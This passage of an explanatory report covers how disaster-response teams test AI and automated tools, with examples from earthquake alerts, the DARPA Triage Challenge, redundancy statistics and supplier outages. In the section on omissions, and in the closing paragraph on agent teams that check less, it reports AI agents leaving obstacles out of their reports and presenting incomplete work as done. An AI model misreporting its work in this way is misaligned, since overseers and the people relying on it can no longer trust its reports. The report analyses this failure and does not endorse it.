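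The company has since changed the algorithm. In a simulation of the first earthquake, the new version sent ten million loud alerts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers already knew which earthquake the new version had to handle. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the system's alerts were justified in a real magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in 2025. But that earthquake was a moderate test, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform in another magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

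Marcou and colleagues suggest warning everyone who might feel even light shaking, which doesn't require a better magnitude estimate. The alert area is then large enough to include many people who turn out to be in serious danger. In their simulation, places with strong shaking got up to 20 seconds of warning, although EPIC still underestimated the magnitude. The drawback is that many people get warnings of shaking they hardly notice.

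A flood forecasting model can fail in the same way if it was trained only on thirty years of moderate floods. The team may not be able to detect the failure from the model's stated confidence, but they can use the river gauge. Once the water rises above every level in the training records, they should treat the forecast as a minimum and move people accordingly.

### False alarms from bad sensor data

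On 4 December 2025, phones in California and Nevada received warnings of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but no earthquake had happened. The warnings came from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) early warning system, which soon cancelled them. The head of ShakeAlert's operations team told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it was the system's first completely false alert.

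USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces a false alert to five seismic stations. Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth picked up city noise. The software's safeguards against signals like these weren't enough to prevent the alert.

Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible safeguard if they fail independently. EPIC, which ShakeAlert uses, needs at least four stations before it reports an earthquake. One communications fault caused three false readings, so two unrelated problems elsewhere were enough to exceed that minimum. If the software had counted the three stations on the faulty link as one, it would have had only three separate sources, too few to report an earthquake. USGS hasn't said it will make this change, and any extra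 check must leave the system fast enough to be useful.

Smaller tools have the same weakness. In the flood search, a failing picture link might send one frame six times. The detector would mark the same floating jacket each time, and the operator would see what looked like six sightings. The operator can catch the repetition with a clock on the screen, or with a rule that two marks count as separate evidence only if the drone took the pictures at different times.

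### Good at one stage, poor at the next

A tool can also fail because a team uses it for a job that resembles the one it does well. *Obshazard-bench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose AI models on 4,202 questions about 127 past disasters in 62 countries. The models received raw satellite measurements of atmospheric temperature and moisture, which forecasters can use without waiting for finished maps. The test imitates the data available in a live emergency but was not run during one. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses.

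| Model | Before the event | During the event | Impact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Claude Opus 4.8 performed best of the four models before an event and worst during it. A team that chose it for its early warnings and kept using it after the storm arrived would have had no sign of the change, because the answers would have looked much the same. Results also varied by hazard. GPT-5.5 scored 0.37 on wildfires and 0.14 on cold waves, and Kimi K2.6 scored about twice as high on the latter. More recent data didn't always help. Between 14 days and three days before the event, Claude's score rose from 0.40 to 0.57, while GPT-5.5's fell from 0.39 to 0.29.

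There are reasons to be cautious about the individual scores. The "during" column covers only one task, predicting when the event will end, with 213 questions. The early-warning scores may overstate the models' ability. The 381 questions about whether a disaster is coming cover 127 events at three points in time, so a disaster seems to have followed in every case. A model that always predicted disaster would do well on those questions, and the test couldn't measure false alarms. Newer models have also replaced all four, and few field teams would give raw satellite readings to a chatbot.

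Uneven performance across hazards and stages is still a good reason to ignore average scores when choosing a tool. If the vendor has no score for the hazard and stage in question, the team should treat that use as untested.

### Inventions and omissions by language models

A language model writes by choosing likely continuations of a text, so it can produce a plausible road number or hospital bed count without having any record of either. A false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. In the wildfire tests by Zhao and colleagues, models working from memory answered few questions about past fires correctly. A crew that relies on a model's memory for local facts should expect no better accuracy.

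Even when the models could query the right database, they got up to one answer in eight wrong. The model should therefore show the record behind each answer. Someone should open that record before a crew acts on the answer, since the record may not exist or may be about a different road. Asking a second model to confirm the answer is a weaker check, because models can make the same errors.

Omissions are harder to notice. An AI agent, a language model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, may hit an obstacle, carry on without the missing piece and report the job as done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and had not taken.

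GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, still have a form of this problem. According to their safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, though they performed about as well on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A field team can write similar instructions, but they may not work as well for a search log as for computer code.

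Suppose an agent in the flood search has to summarise the morning's drone pictures, 20 from each of 12 blocks. The pictures from two blocks won't open, so the agent summarises the rest and writes that it found nobody in the search area. Its statements about the ten blocks may all be correct, but a tired commander could easily think the summary covers all twelve. An ordinary program, separate from the agent, can guard against this by counting the pictures opened in each block and printing the numbers above the summary. The commander then sees that only 200 of the 240 pictures were opened, with zeros beside the two unchecked blocks.

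## Testing before the emergency

Many of the failures above were found only during a real storm or earthquake, but earlier testing could have revealed some of them more safely. A team can test a field tool in four stages, each more realistic than the last. The team runs the tool on recordings of past events, then on deliberately damaged copies of those recordings, then in a staged exercise with the people who will use it. In the last stage, called *shadow running*, the tool processes live data from a real emergency while nobody acts on its output.

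| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that permits the next step (flood, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often the detector misses people or raises false alarms | How people use the output; delays over a real link | No misses among 30 people in independent scenes |
| Damaged inputs | Where performance drops, and whether anyone would notice | Combinations of problems that nobody thought to simulate | Misses stay within the limit throughout the operating envelope; outside it, the operator can see that something is wrong |
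| Staged exercise | Whether crews do better with the tool than without it | Real injuries, fear and weather | Crews find at least as many people as without the detector, and reviewed marks arrive within ten minutes |
| Shadow running | Whether the tool keeps working on live inputs | How its output would change decisions; rare failures | Several complete searches with no unexplained failure |

Before seeing any data, the team should write down the results it will require, which should depend on how the tool will be used. In the flood search, crews visit every priority block regardless of what the detector marks, so the team might accept a detector that misses up to 10% of people. If crews instead skipped blocks where the detector found no one, a miss could leave someone behind, so the team would need a much lower limit and many more trials.

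### Recorded data

Recordings are easy to reuse, and someone can work out afterwards who was in each picture. They must come from events that were not used to build the model, as they did for the Florida damage model. If a vendor trains a detector on half the pictures from one flood and tests it on the other half, the test pictures will show the same roofs in the same light as the training pictures. A buyer can ask the vendor for the names and dates of the events used for training and testing.

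A clean record on such a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of people and each person is an independent trial. The chance that it finds all *n* of them is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*. Sixty clean trials therefore support only the claim that the miss rate is below 5%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

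Each miss raises the number of trials required.

| Misses | Upper bound | Trials for "below 10%" | Trials for "below 5%" | Trials for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47 | 95 | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63 | 126 | 630 |

Each trial must include a person who could be found, because pictures of empty water can only test for false alarms. The team must also fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. A detector that misses 5% of people has about a one in twenty chance of completing 60 trials without a miss. If a vendor runs that 60-trial test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance of reporting no misses rises to about one in five.

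### Why 300 pictures may count as ten trials

The 3/*n* rule fails when the trials resemble one another. Suppose a vendor flies a drone over a lake one afternoon and takes 30 pictures of each of ten volunteers. The detector finds the volunteer in all 300 pictures, so the vendor claims a miss rate below 1%. But the 30 pictures of each volunteer show the same jacket against the same water, so if the detector succeeds on one, it will probably succeed on the rest.

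Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 pictures count as about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to roughly 15%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The 26% comes from the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because every result is the same, so they have to assume a value.

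Even ten may be too high, since all the volunteers shared the same camera and the same afternoon light. Pictures of a blue lake won't show whether the detector fails over brown floodwater, however many the team takes. For the same money, a team usually learns more from one person at each of 30 sites than from 30 people at one site.

### Damaged inputs

For the next test, the team takes recordings that the tool handled well and gradually degrades them. The team can shrink the pictures, add glare, freeze a frame or shift the recorded position by 20 m, then note where misses begin to rise and whether the screen shows any sign of trouble. If someone had run the Florida damage model on shrunken copies of its test pictures, the problem at Dekle Beach could have appeared before the hurricane. The degraded copies help locate a limit, but they can't lower the upper bound on the miss rate because they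 are not new independent trials.

Simulated damage to pictures is also simpler than real damage. Software can draw rain across a picture, but real rain also wets the lens and shakes the drone. So the team should collect some pictures in bad weather, if it can fly the drone safely.

Teams need to test communication links as well as pictures. In the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an earlier contest for disaster robots, the organisers deliberately gave teams a slow, intermittent connection. Only three of 23 teams completed all eight tasks, which included opening a door and climbing stairs, according to The Robot Report. The tasks were hard in themselves, so that result doesn't show how much the connection affected performance. To measure that, a team has to run the same task over both a good connection and a poor one.

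### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Unlike a test on recordings, a staged exercise can show whether a tool helps anyone, because people have to use its output. The organisers also know where every casualty is. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Triage Challenge, a three-year competition for robots that find and assess casualties. Teams and medics first worked together at the 2025 event. According to DARPA (2025), smoke and darkness complicated that event's mock plane crash and night ambush. The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas.

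DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) split the final into tests of single abilities, called gates, and runs with medics. The gates covered finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. In the rapid triage gate, teams received the casualties' positions beforehand, so a robot that was poor at searching could still show whether it recognised severe bleeding. Separate tests like these help a team find which part of a system is failing.

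The score for finding casualties rewarded speed as well as completeness. Every five seconds during a 15-minute run, DARPA counted the casualties found so far and subtracted half a point for each false report. The final score was the sum of these counts as a percentage of the highest possible sum, which a team would reach by finding everyone immediately. This suits a contest but not a commander, because a team that finds half the casualties immediately and never finds the rest scores 50, the same as a team that finds everyone at the halfway point. The half-point penalty may not suit a flood search either, where one false report can waste more of a boat crew's time than one real sighting saves.

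The four best teams went on to the runs with medics, provided they had a working display and had run on their own at least 60% of the time in the first three gates. Ranking works for a competition, but a rescue team needs a fixed standard, because the best of several tools can still be too poor to use.

Each run with medics lasted 25 minutes. The robots started alone, and the medics entered after ten minutes. From then on, casualties with life-threatening injuries could "die" at times the organisers had set in advance. A medic who arrived early enough to treat such a casualty scored a life saved. Lives saved made up 20% of the basic score, and the robots' speed and accuracy in locating and sorting casualties 50%.

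### The 2026 final

*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, an Italian news article from TecnoAndroid, reports that RoboScout, the University of Maryland team that won the challenge, found every casualty together with its medics, while two medics working alone found about half. Infobae gives the same comparison and credits it to the technology site Ars Technica.

The gap is large, and a comparison with unaided medics is much more useful than a robot's score alone, but the gap still has several possible explanations. RoboScout's robots had ten minutes to search before its medics entered, which is realistic only if robots can reach a disaster ten minutes before an ambulance. The rules also allowed each team up to six crew members and ten robots in these runs, so some of the gain may come from extra people and equipment. A buyer would want to know what two medics could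 do with six more searchers on foot. The rules don't describe the medics-only runs, and the news accounts don't give their number or length.

A single run in which every casualty was found is also a small sample. TecnoAndroid reports 54 casualties in the tornado scenario in one place and implies 34 in another. Even if each casualty had been an independent trial, finding all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of about 5% for 54 casualties or 8% for 34. The trials were not independent, because the same robots searched for all the casualties on the same course.

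The semi-finals counted each team's best day run and best night run, but a single final run decided the title. RoboScout came second in the semi-finals and beat the leader, DART, in the final run. A single run is weak evidence that one system is better than another. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, quotes DARPA's director as saying the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of teams of humans and machines. The published comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that one such team found far more casualties than two medics did on these courses.

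Operators steered the robots by hand for nearly 40% of each run. The rules barred them from helping the software to identify or assess casualties, but someone steering by live video could still turn a robot towards a person they had noticed. A rescue service without such skilled operators might get worse results. But the 40% may not reflect how much steering the robots needed, because DARPA gave 15 bonus points to teams whose robots ran on their own for at least 60% of the time. A team could therefore steer for up to 40% of the time and still get the bonus, and RoboScout stayed just within that limit.

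The final also exposed problems that don't appear in the rankings. Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, told reporters that nothing worked on the first day. The team retrained its models overnight and recovered, which was impressive, but its later results came from models adjusted after a day at the test site. Responders to a tornado won't get a practice day, so the first day may better show how the system would perform somewhere new.

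In the deciding run, RoboScout's medics stopped treating people five minutes before the end to review their priorities, and they found three cases of hidden internal bleeding. DART's drones were faster but could assess each casualty only once. Repeat assessment is useful when patients get worse, but the timing of RoboScout's review suited the contest, because DARPA scored evacuation priorities against each casualty's condition in the last five minutes. Medics in a real disaster can't time a review this way because they don't know when the response will end.

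### What actors leave untested

About 500 volunteers played the casualties, with false wounds and warmed stage blood that cooled on the ground as real blood does. Actors can't fake an abnormal pulse, so for the vital signs gate DARPA used athletes pedalling on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting pulses of around 40. RoboScout's robots read the pulse from small changes in skin colour. A cyclist with a fast pulse usually has flushed skin, but someone who has lost a lot of blood may have an equally fast pulse and pale, cold skin. RoboScout's prize for accurate vital signs is therefore poor evidence of how well its robots would read the vital signs of the patients who most need help.

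The models had also learned mainly from simulated conditions. Jeremy Pamplin, the DARPA programme manager, said they still needed checking against data from real trauma patients, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* ("A US university team won $1.5 million in a defence agency's contest"). A model trained and tested on wounds simulated with make-up can do well by recognising the make-up. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the winning team, says more generally in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss what their training data never included.

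DARPA excluded uncontrolled fire, hazardous materials and extreme temperatures, and it could delay runs for high wind or heavy rain. These limits protected the volunteers but also removed much of what makes a flood or wildfire difficult. The organisers supplied a wireless network too, but they banned internet access during runs, a realistic restriction that any team can copy at no cost.

Staged events also tend to place many casualties in a small area, which makes false alarms seem less important than they are. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 100 pictures. In an exercise with 200 pictures and 40 people, it would produce two false alarms and up to 40 correct detections. In a real search with 2,000 pictures and five people, it would produce 20 false alarms and at most five correct detections. An operator who learned to trust the detector in the exercise could spend most of the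 real search checking false alarms.

### Exercises a local team can afford

Few rescue teams could stage anything on DARPA's scale, but some could join an existing drill by asking its organisers to let them run a tool alongside the normal response. More than 500 volunteers and 50 hospitals and other health facilities signed up for one such drill in the San Antonio area in October 2026, according to KSAT's *Mass casualty drill to test San Antonio-area hospitals, EMS response* (2026).

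Smaller exercises can work too. *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (2026) describes a mock fertiliser explosion for testing augmented-reality headsets. Twenty actors from a local troupe play the casualties, each with injuries from a fixed list. Such a list lets organisers compare a crew using the tool with a crew working without it, on casualties of equal difficulty. The organisers should move the actors between runs so that nobody can tell the next crew where they are.

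Teams testing a tool can easily leave out a run without it for comparison. Before the final, RoboScout rehearsed with two medics on a mock motorway pile-up with about two dozen casualties. One medic told Tucker that live pictures from a distance were "game-changing", and he may well be right. But Tucker describes no run without the robots, and a medic can't easily judge how many casualties he would have found on his own.

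### Shadow running

A tool that helps in an exercise can still fail on an ordinary working day, when the batteries are old and another agency is using the radio channel. In shadow running, the flood team would fly its drone and run the detector during a real search, but a reviewer with no part in directing the crews would watch the screen. The reviewer would log each mark and the time it appeared. Afterwards, the team would compare the log with the places where crews found people.

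The commander should not see the screen, because a glance at it may lead them to send a crew to a mark, and the team then can't tell what would have happened without the detector. But the reviewer can't stay silent on seeing a person whom no crew has reached. The plan should therefore say beforehand that the reviewer will report any probable person in danger and note that this result no longer belongs in the comparison, which is a small loss to the test.

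Shadow running tends to undercount misses, because the log shows no error if neither the crews nor the detector finds someone. Shadow running is also slow. A team with three searches a year and five people to find in each gets at most 15 trials a year, so it would need two years without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 10%, and twenty years for below 1%. By then the software would have changed many times. The team should use recordings to measure miss rates and shadow running to find faults that show up within a few searches, such as late marks or a link that drops behind a hill.

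### What the test report must state

A commander needs to know how the tool was tested, what it was compared with, what it missed and how long it took to give a usable answer. In an invented report on the flood detector, the team ran five searches with ten people placed in each, then repeated them without the detector, using different crews and placing the people in new positions.

| Entry | Result (invented) |
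|---|---|
| Conditions | Two rivers; daylight, dry, wind 3 to 7 m/s, drone at 50 m; software version and date |
| Baseline | Crews found 37 of 50 people without the detector and 42 of 50 with it |
| Misses | The link failed in one search, so ten people got no mark; the detector missed two others, and the operator discarded three correct marks |
| False alarms | They cost crews at most 50 minutes in any one search |
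| Time to a usable answer | 31 correct marks reached the commander within ten minutes; four came later |
| Not tested | Rain, dusk, people mostly under water |

The detector itself missed only two people, a figure a vendor might advertise, but the commander received a correct mark in time for 31 of 50 people (62%). Leaving out the search with the failed link would raise this to 31 of 40 (78%). *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), by a team in the DARPA contest, analyses two of three scenarios because technical problems limited the data from the third. That is reasonable in a study of how to combine sensor readings, but a commander needs a figure that includes such failures, because equipment can also fail in a real emergency.

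Tests should check each response time against a deadline, because an average can hide answers that came too late. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a set of DARPA field tests in which a correct report of severe bleeding earned four points within a set time and two points afterwards. However, a late report may not help a patient who is bleeding to death.

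Crews found five more people with the detector, but a gap of five out of 50 could easily arise by chance. The report should also state this beside the figure in the baseline entry. The gap would justify further trials, but it doesn't yet show that the detector helps crews find more people.

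## Redundancy and fallback

In the invented test above, the detector missed two people, and a failed link left ten more without a mark. A second detector on the same drone might have found the two, but it couldn't have helped the ten. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job. Its main weakness is the *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

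### What a second detector buys

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of people, and the operator reviews anything that either of them marks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The *beta-factor model* allows for shared causes. It assigns a share *β* of each detector's misses to causes that affect both, such as glare, and treats the rest as independent. If each detector misses a share *q* of people, the chance that both miss someone is

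*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

With *q* = 10% and *β* = 20%, this is 0.02 + 0.08², or 2.6%. The table gives the share of people that every detector misses, assuming a shared cause affects all the detectors.

| Misses from a shared cause (*β*) | One detector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

At a *β* of 20%, adding a third detector lowers the joint miss rate only from 2.6% to 2.1%. Keeping two detectors and halving the shared causes lowers it to 1.8%, so a team may gain more from photographing each block from a second direction than from buying more software.

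The second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector marks something in 5% of empty pictures, the operator may have to review nearly twice as many empty pictures. The team could require both detectors to agree, but then the system misses the person if either detector does. At a *β* of 20%, this raises the miss rate to about 17%.

Detectors can miss the same people even without a shared fault, because some people are harder to find. Suppose 90 of 100 people are in the open, where each detector misses 2%, and ten are under branches, where each misses 82%. Each detector misses ten people across all 100. Even if the detectors' misses are independent within each group, the second detector finds only about three of the people the first one misses, leaving about seven that neither finds.

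### Programs that fail together

Having different people write the same program does not guarantee that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Without discussing it with the others, each student wrote a program to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 trial cases and then ran on a million more, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent.

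Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Separate training didn't prevent shared faults, which appeared at both universities.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 131.

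Part of that improvement comes from two sound programs outvoting a single bad one, which failed 10,469 cases and accounts for more than half of the average of 387. But nearly a third of the groups still failed at least one case, and the worst failed 419. The published counts suggest that about 18 programs failed on those same cases, mostly because they calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. Voting protects against a mistake by one program, but it fails when two of the three make the same mistake.

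### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

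Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The correction that reduced 300 lake pictures to about 19 trials also reduces these nine votes to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar models would provide only about 2.6.

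All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people who were sometimes divided. But Kohli also found that the models were equivalent to about two independent votes when they had to choose the better of two responses.

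A vote among several models can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A panel can still help a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, but testing the candidates on the actual job would probably help more.

Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's method, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Asking one model several times doesn't solve this, because the same model with the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes (*Model Capability Dominates*, 2026).

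None of these experiments tested person detectors, so a rescue team has to run both detectors on the same recordings to measure how often both miss the same person. Showing that the pair jointly misses fewer than 1% of people takes about 300 trials without a joint miss, as many as a single detector would need to show the same rate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish that failures are independent at the far lower failure rates required of life-critical software.

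### Use a different method

Two tools are less likely to fail at the same time if they measure different things. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that the University of Pennsylvania entered in the DARPA contest. In the second year, the robots measured breathing with a thermal camera, which detects warm breath near the nostrils, and used radar when the camera gave no result. The camera needs a clear view of the face and air well below body temperature. The radar needs neither, but it works badly if the casualty moves.

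The first year's backup was much worse. When the radar gave no breathing rate, the system used a neural network that worked from ordinary video and tended to give everyone an average rate. For pulse, the same network usually gave 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true value. A casualty whose heart is racing from blood loss would appear to have a normal pulse, which is more dangerous than no reading.

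In a flood, the team could compare a machine-learning forecast with one from a physics model that calculates how water moves down the valley. Hurricane forecasters blend different models for similar reasons. But if both flood models use the same broken river gauge, they may give the same wrong water level.

A person can also provide a different method, depending on the job. The drone operator reviews only the pictures the detector marks, so the operator can catch false alarms but not misses. A lookout on a bridge can see people the detector missed and doesn't depend on the drone's camera, battery or link. Darkness and heavy rain would still hamper the lookout and the drone.

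### A network that fills in missing readings

In the first round of the DARPA contest, a team led by Carnegie Mellon University estimated missing readings from the ones it had. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* describes separate programs that looked for nine signs, including severe bleeding, head wounds and open eyes. A *Bayesian network* linked the signs through probabilities, which the developers set with the help of three emergency medicine experts. For example, they gave a casualty with a head wound a 0.7 probability of having closed eyes. When a sensor detects one sign, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

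The team analysed two runs with 20 casualties, or 180 possible answers.

| | Sensors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 55 (31%) | 171 (95%) |
| Correct answers | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 75 |
| Published accuracy among answers given | 46% | 56% |

The network produced 71 more correct answers, but also 45 more wrong ones. Wrong answers and blanks both scored zero in the contest, so the team lost nothing by guessing. In a real emergency, a wrong "no severe bleeding" could lead a medic to treat someone else first.

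The 95% is also a poor measure of the sensors, because the network gave all nine answers for each of the 19 casualties the robots found, out of 20. For head wounds, torso wounds and movement, the sensors alone gave no answers in either run, yet the network gave 19 answers for each sign. It was right about head wounds in 15 of 19 cases, but if most casualties had no head wound, always answering "normal" might have done as well. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* compares the network with random guessing, which is easier to beat.

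Because the network fills every gap, the screen looks complete and can hide a dead sensor. Without the network, an operator would see three signs blank for every casualty and might check the equipment. The network also treats each reading it receives as certain, so one faulty reading can distort its other estimates. The developers warn of such cascading errors, although they saw none in their tests.

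The screen should therefore show which values are estimates and how old the last real reading is. Hughes and colleagues built a display of each robot's sensor health, which helps with the same problem. The team could also let estimates move a casualty up the queue but never down, much as a missing mark can't be used to clear a block in the flood search.

### Handing control to a simpler method

*Runtime assurance* lets a team use a capable but unproven tool with a simpler system as a backup. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: the advanced tool, a simple method that engineers can check thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control between them. The monitor has to switch to the simple method while that method can still prevent harm.

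Suppose the flood detector can steer the drone towards a possible person, and a power line crosses the street. A simple fallback is to brake and hover. At 8 m/s, with half a second's delay, the drone travels 4 m before it starts to brake. If it slows by 4 m/s every second, it needs another 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 m to stop. That makes 12 m in total, so taking over 10 m from the line would be too late, even if nothing had gone wrong by then. With another 5 m allowed for error in the drone's position, the monitor must take over at least 17 m from the line.

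The same design works for a tool that only gives advice. A monitor can check the age of each picture, its resolution and the wind speed. If any of these is outside the operating envelope, the monitor blanks the detector's marks and sounds an alarm, and the crews continue searching by hand. The monitor should have its own source of information where possible, because a clock that freezes along with the picture can't show that the picture is old.

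A simple monitor can't check whether the detector has missed someone, because it would have to find that person itself. The team can check for a total failure by leaving a brightly coloured dummy on a roof that the drone passes on every flight. If the detector doesn't mark the dummy, the operator stops using the detector. If it does, the system is running but may still miss people, who are harder to see.

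### Fail-safe and fail-operational

After a failure, a *fail-safe* system stops in a harmless state, while a *fail-operational* system keeps working. Knight and Leveson describe a fail-safe system on Swedish railways, where two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red if their results differed, which would delay trains but usually keep them safe.

On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing used for take-off and landing. If the programs' outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land using backup procedures.

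A rescue is more like the aircraft because the search has to continue after equipment fails. The detector can fail safe by going visibly blank, and the drone can return to its launch point, but people are still on roofs. A plan that includes only "stop using the detector" leaves out how to continue the search without it.

When two programs disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right, so a disagreement can justify stopping but not choosing one answer. The comparison also misses any mistake that both programs make.

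### Power, networks and suppliers

If two detectors run on separate computers but both computers use one generator, the generator is a single point of failure. The team's only router is another if both the satellite link and the mobile network connect through it. The team can find such dependencies by tracing each tool's power and data back to their sources and circling anything that appears more than once.

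The Pennsylvania team stopped relying on a base station to analyze its robots' images. In the first year, the image model needed about 24 GB of graphics memory, but the robots had only 20 GB, so they sent pictures to the base station. This took up to 30 seconds per casualty and became a bottleneck for the whole group. For the second year, the team put smaller models on the robots themselves. The robots also store their results and send them when the radio connection is strong, so a brief loss of contact delays the results but doesn't erase them.

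A field team can lose access to an AI model that runs on a supplier's computers even when the team's own equipment is working. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and that the models were offline for 18 days. A rescue team that relied on either model would have lost access to it that evening.

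Anthropic's other models kept working, so a team that had already tested one could have switched to it. That backup wouldn't have helped federal agencies after President Trump's earlier order, in February, to stop using any of Anthropic's technology (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). It is also hard to predict which models might be affected next. Conner (2026) notes in a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, that the government's framework for AI models was still unpublished in October and that it was unclear which models it covered.

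The table shows which backups would still work during each of four kinds of failure. It assumes that the team reaches every model through one laptop and that the stored model comes from another supplier.

| Backup | One model withdrawn | Supplier barred | Internet fails | Laptop fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another remote model, same supplier | Works | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Remote model, different supplier | Works | Works | Stops | Stops |
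| Model stored on the laptop | Works | Works | Works | Stops |
| Crews with paper maps | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Each backup model needs its own tests and operating envelope. The team should also ask which tools neighbouring services use. If every service in the region depends on the same remote model, an outage will affect them all at once, when they might need each other's help.

### When AI agents check less as a team

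Adding AI agents for redundancy, so that they check one another's work, can lead to less checking. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running the same model.

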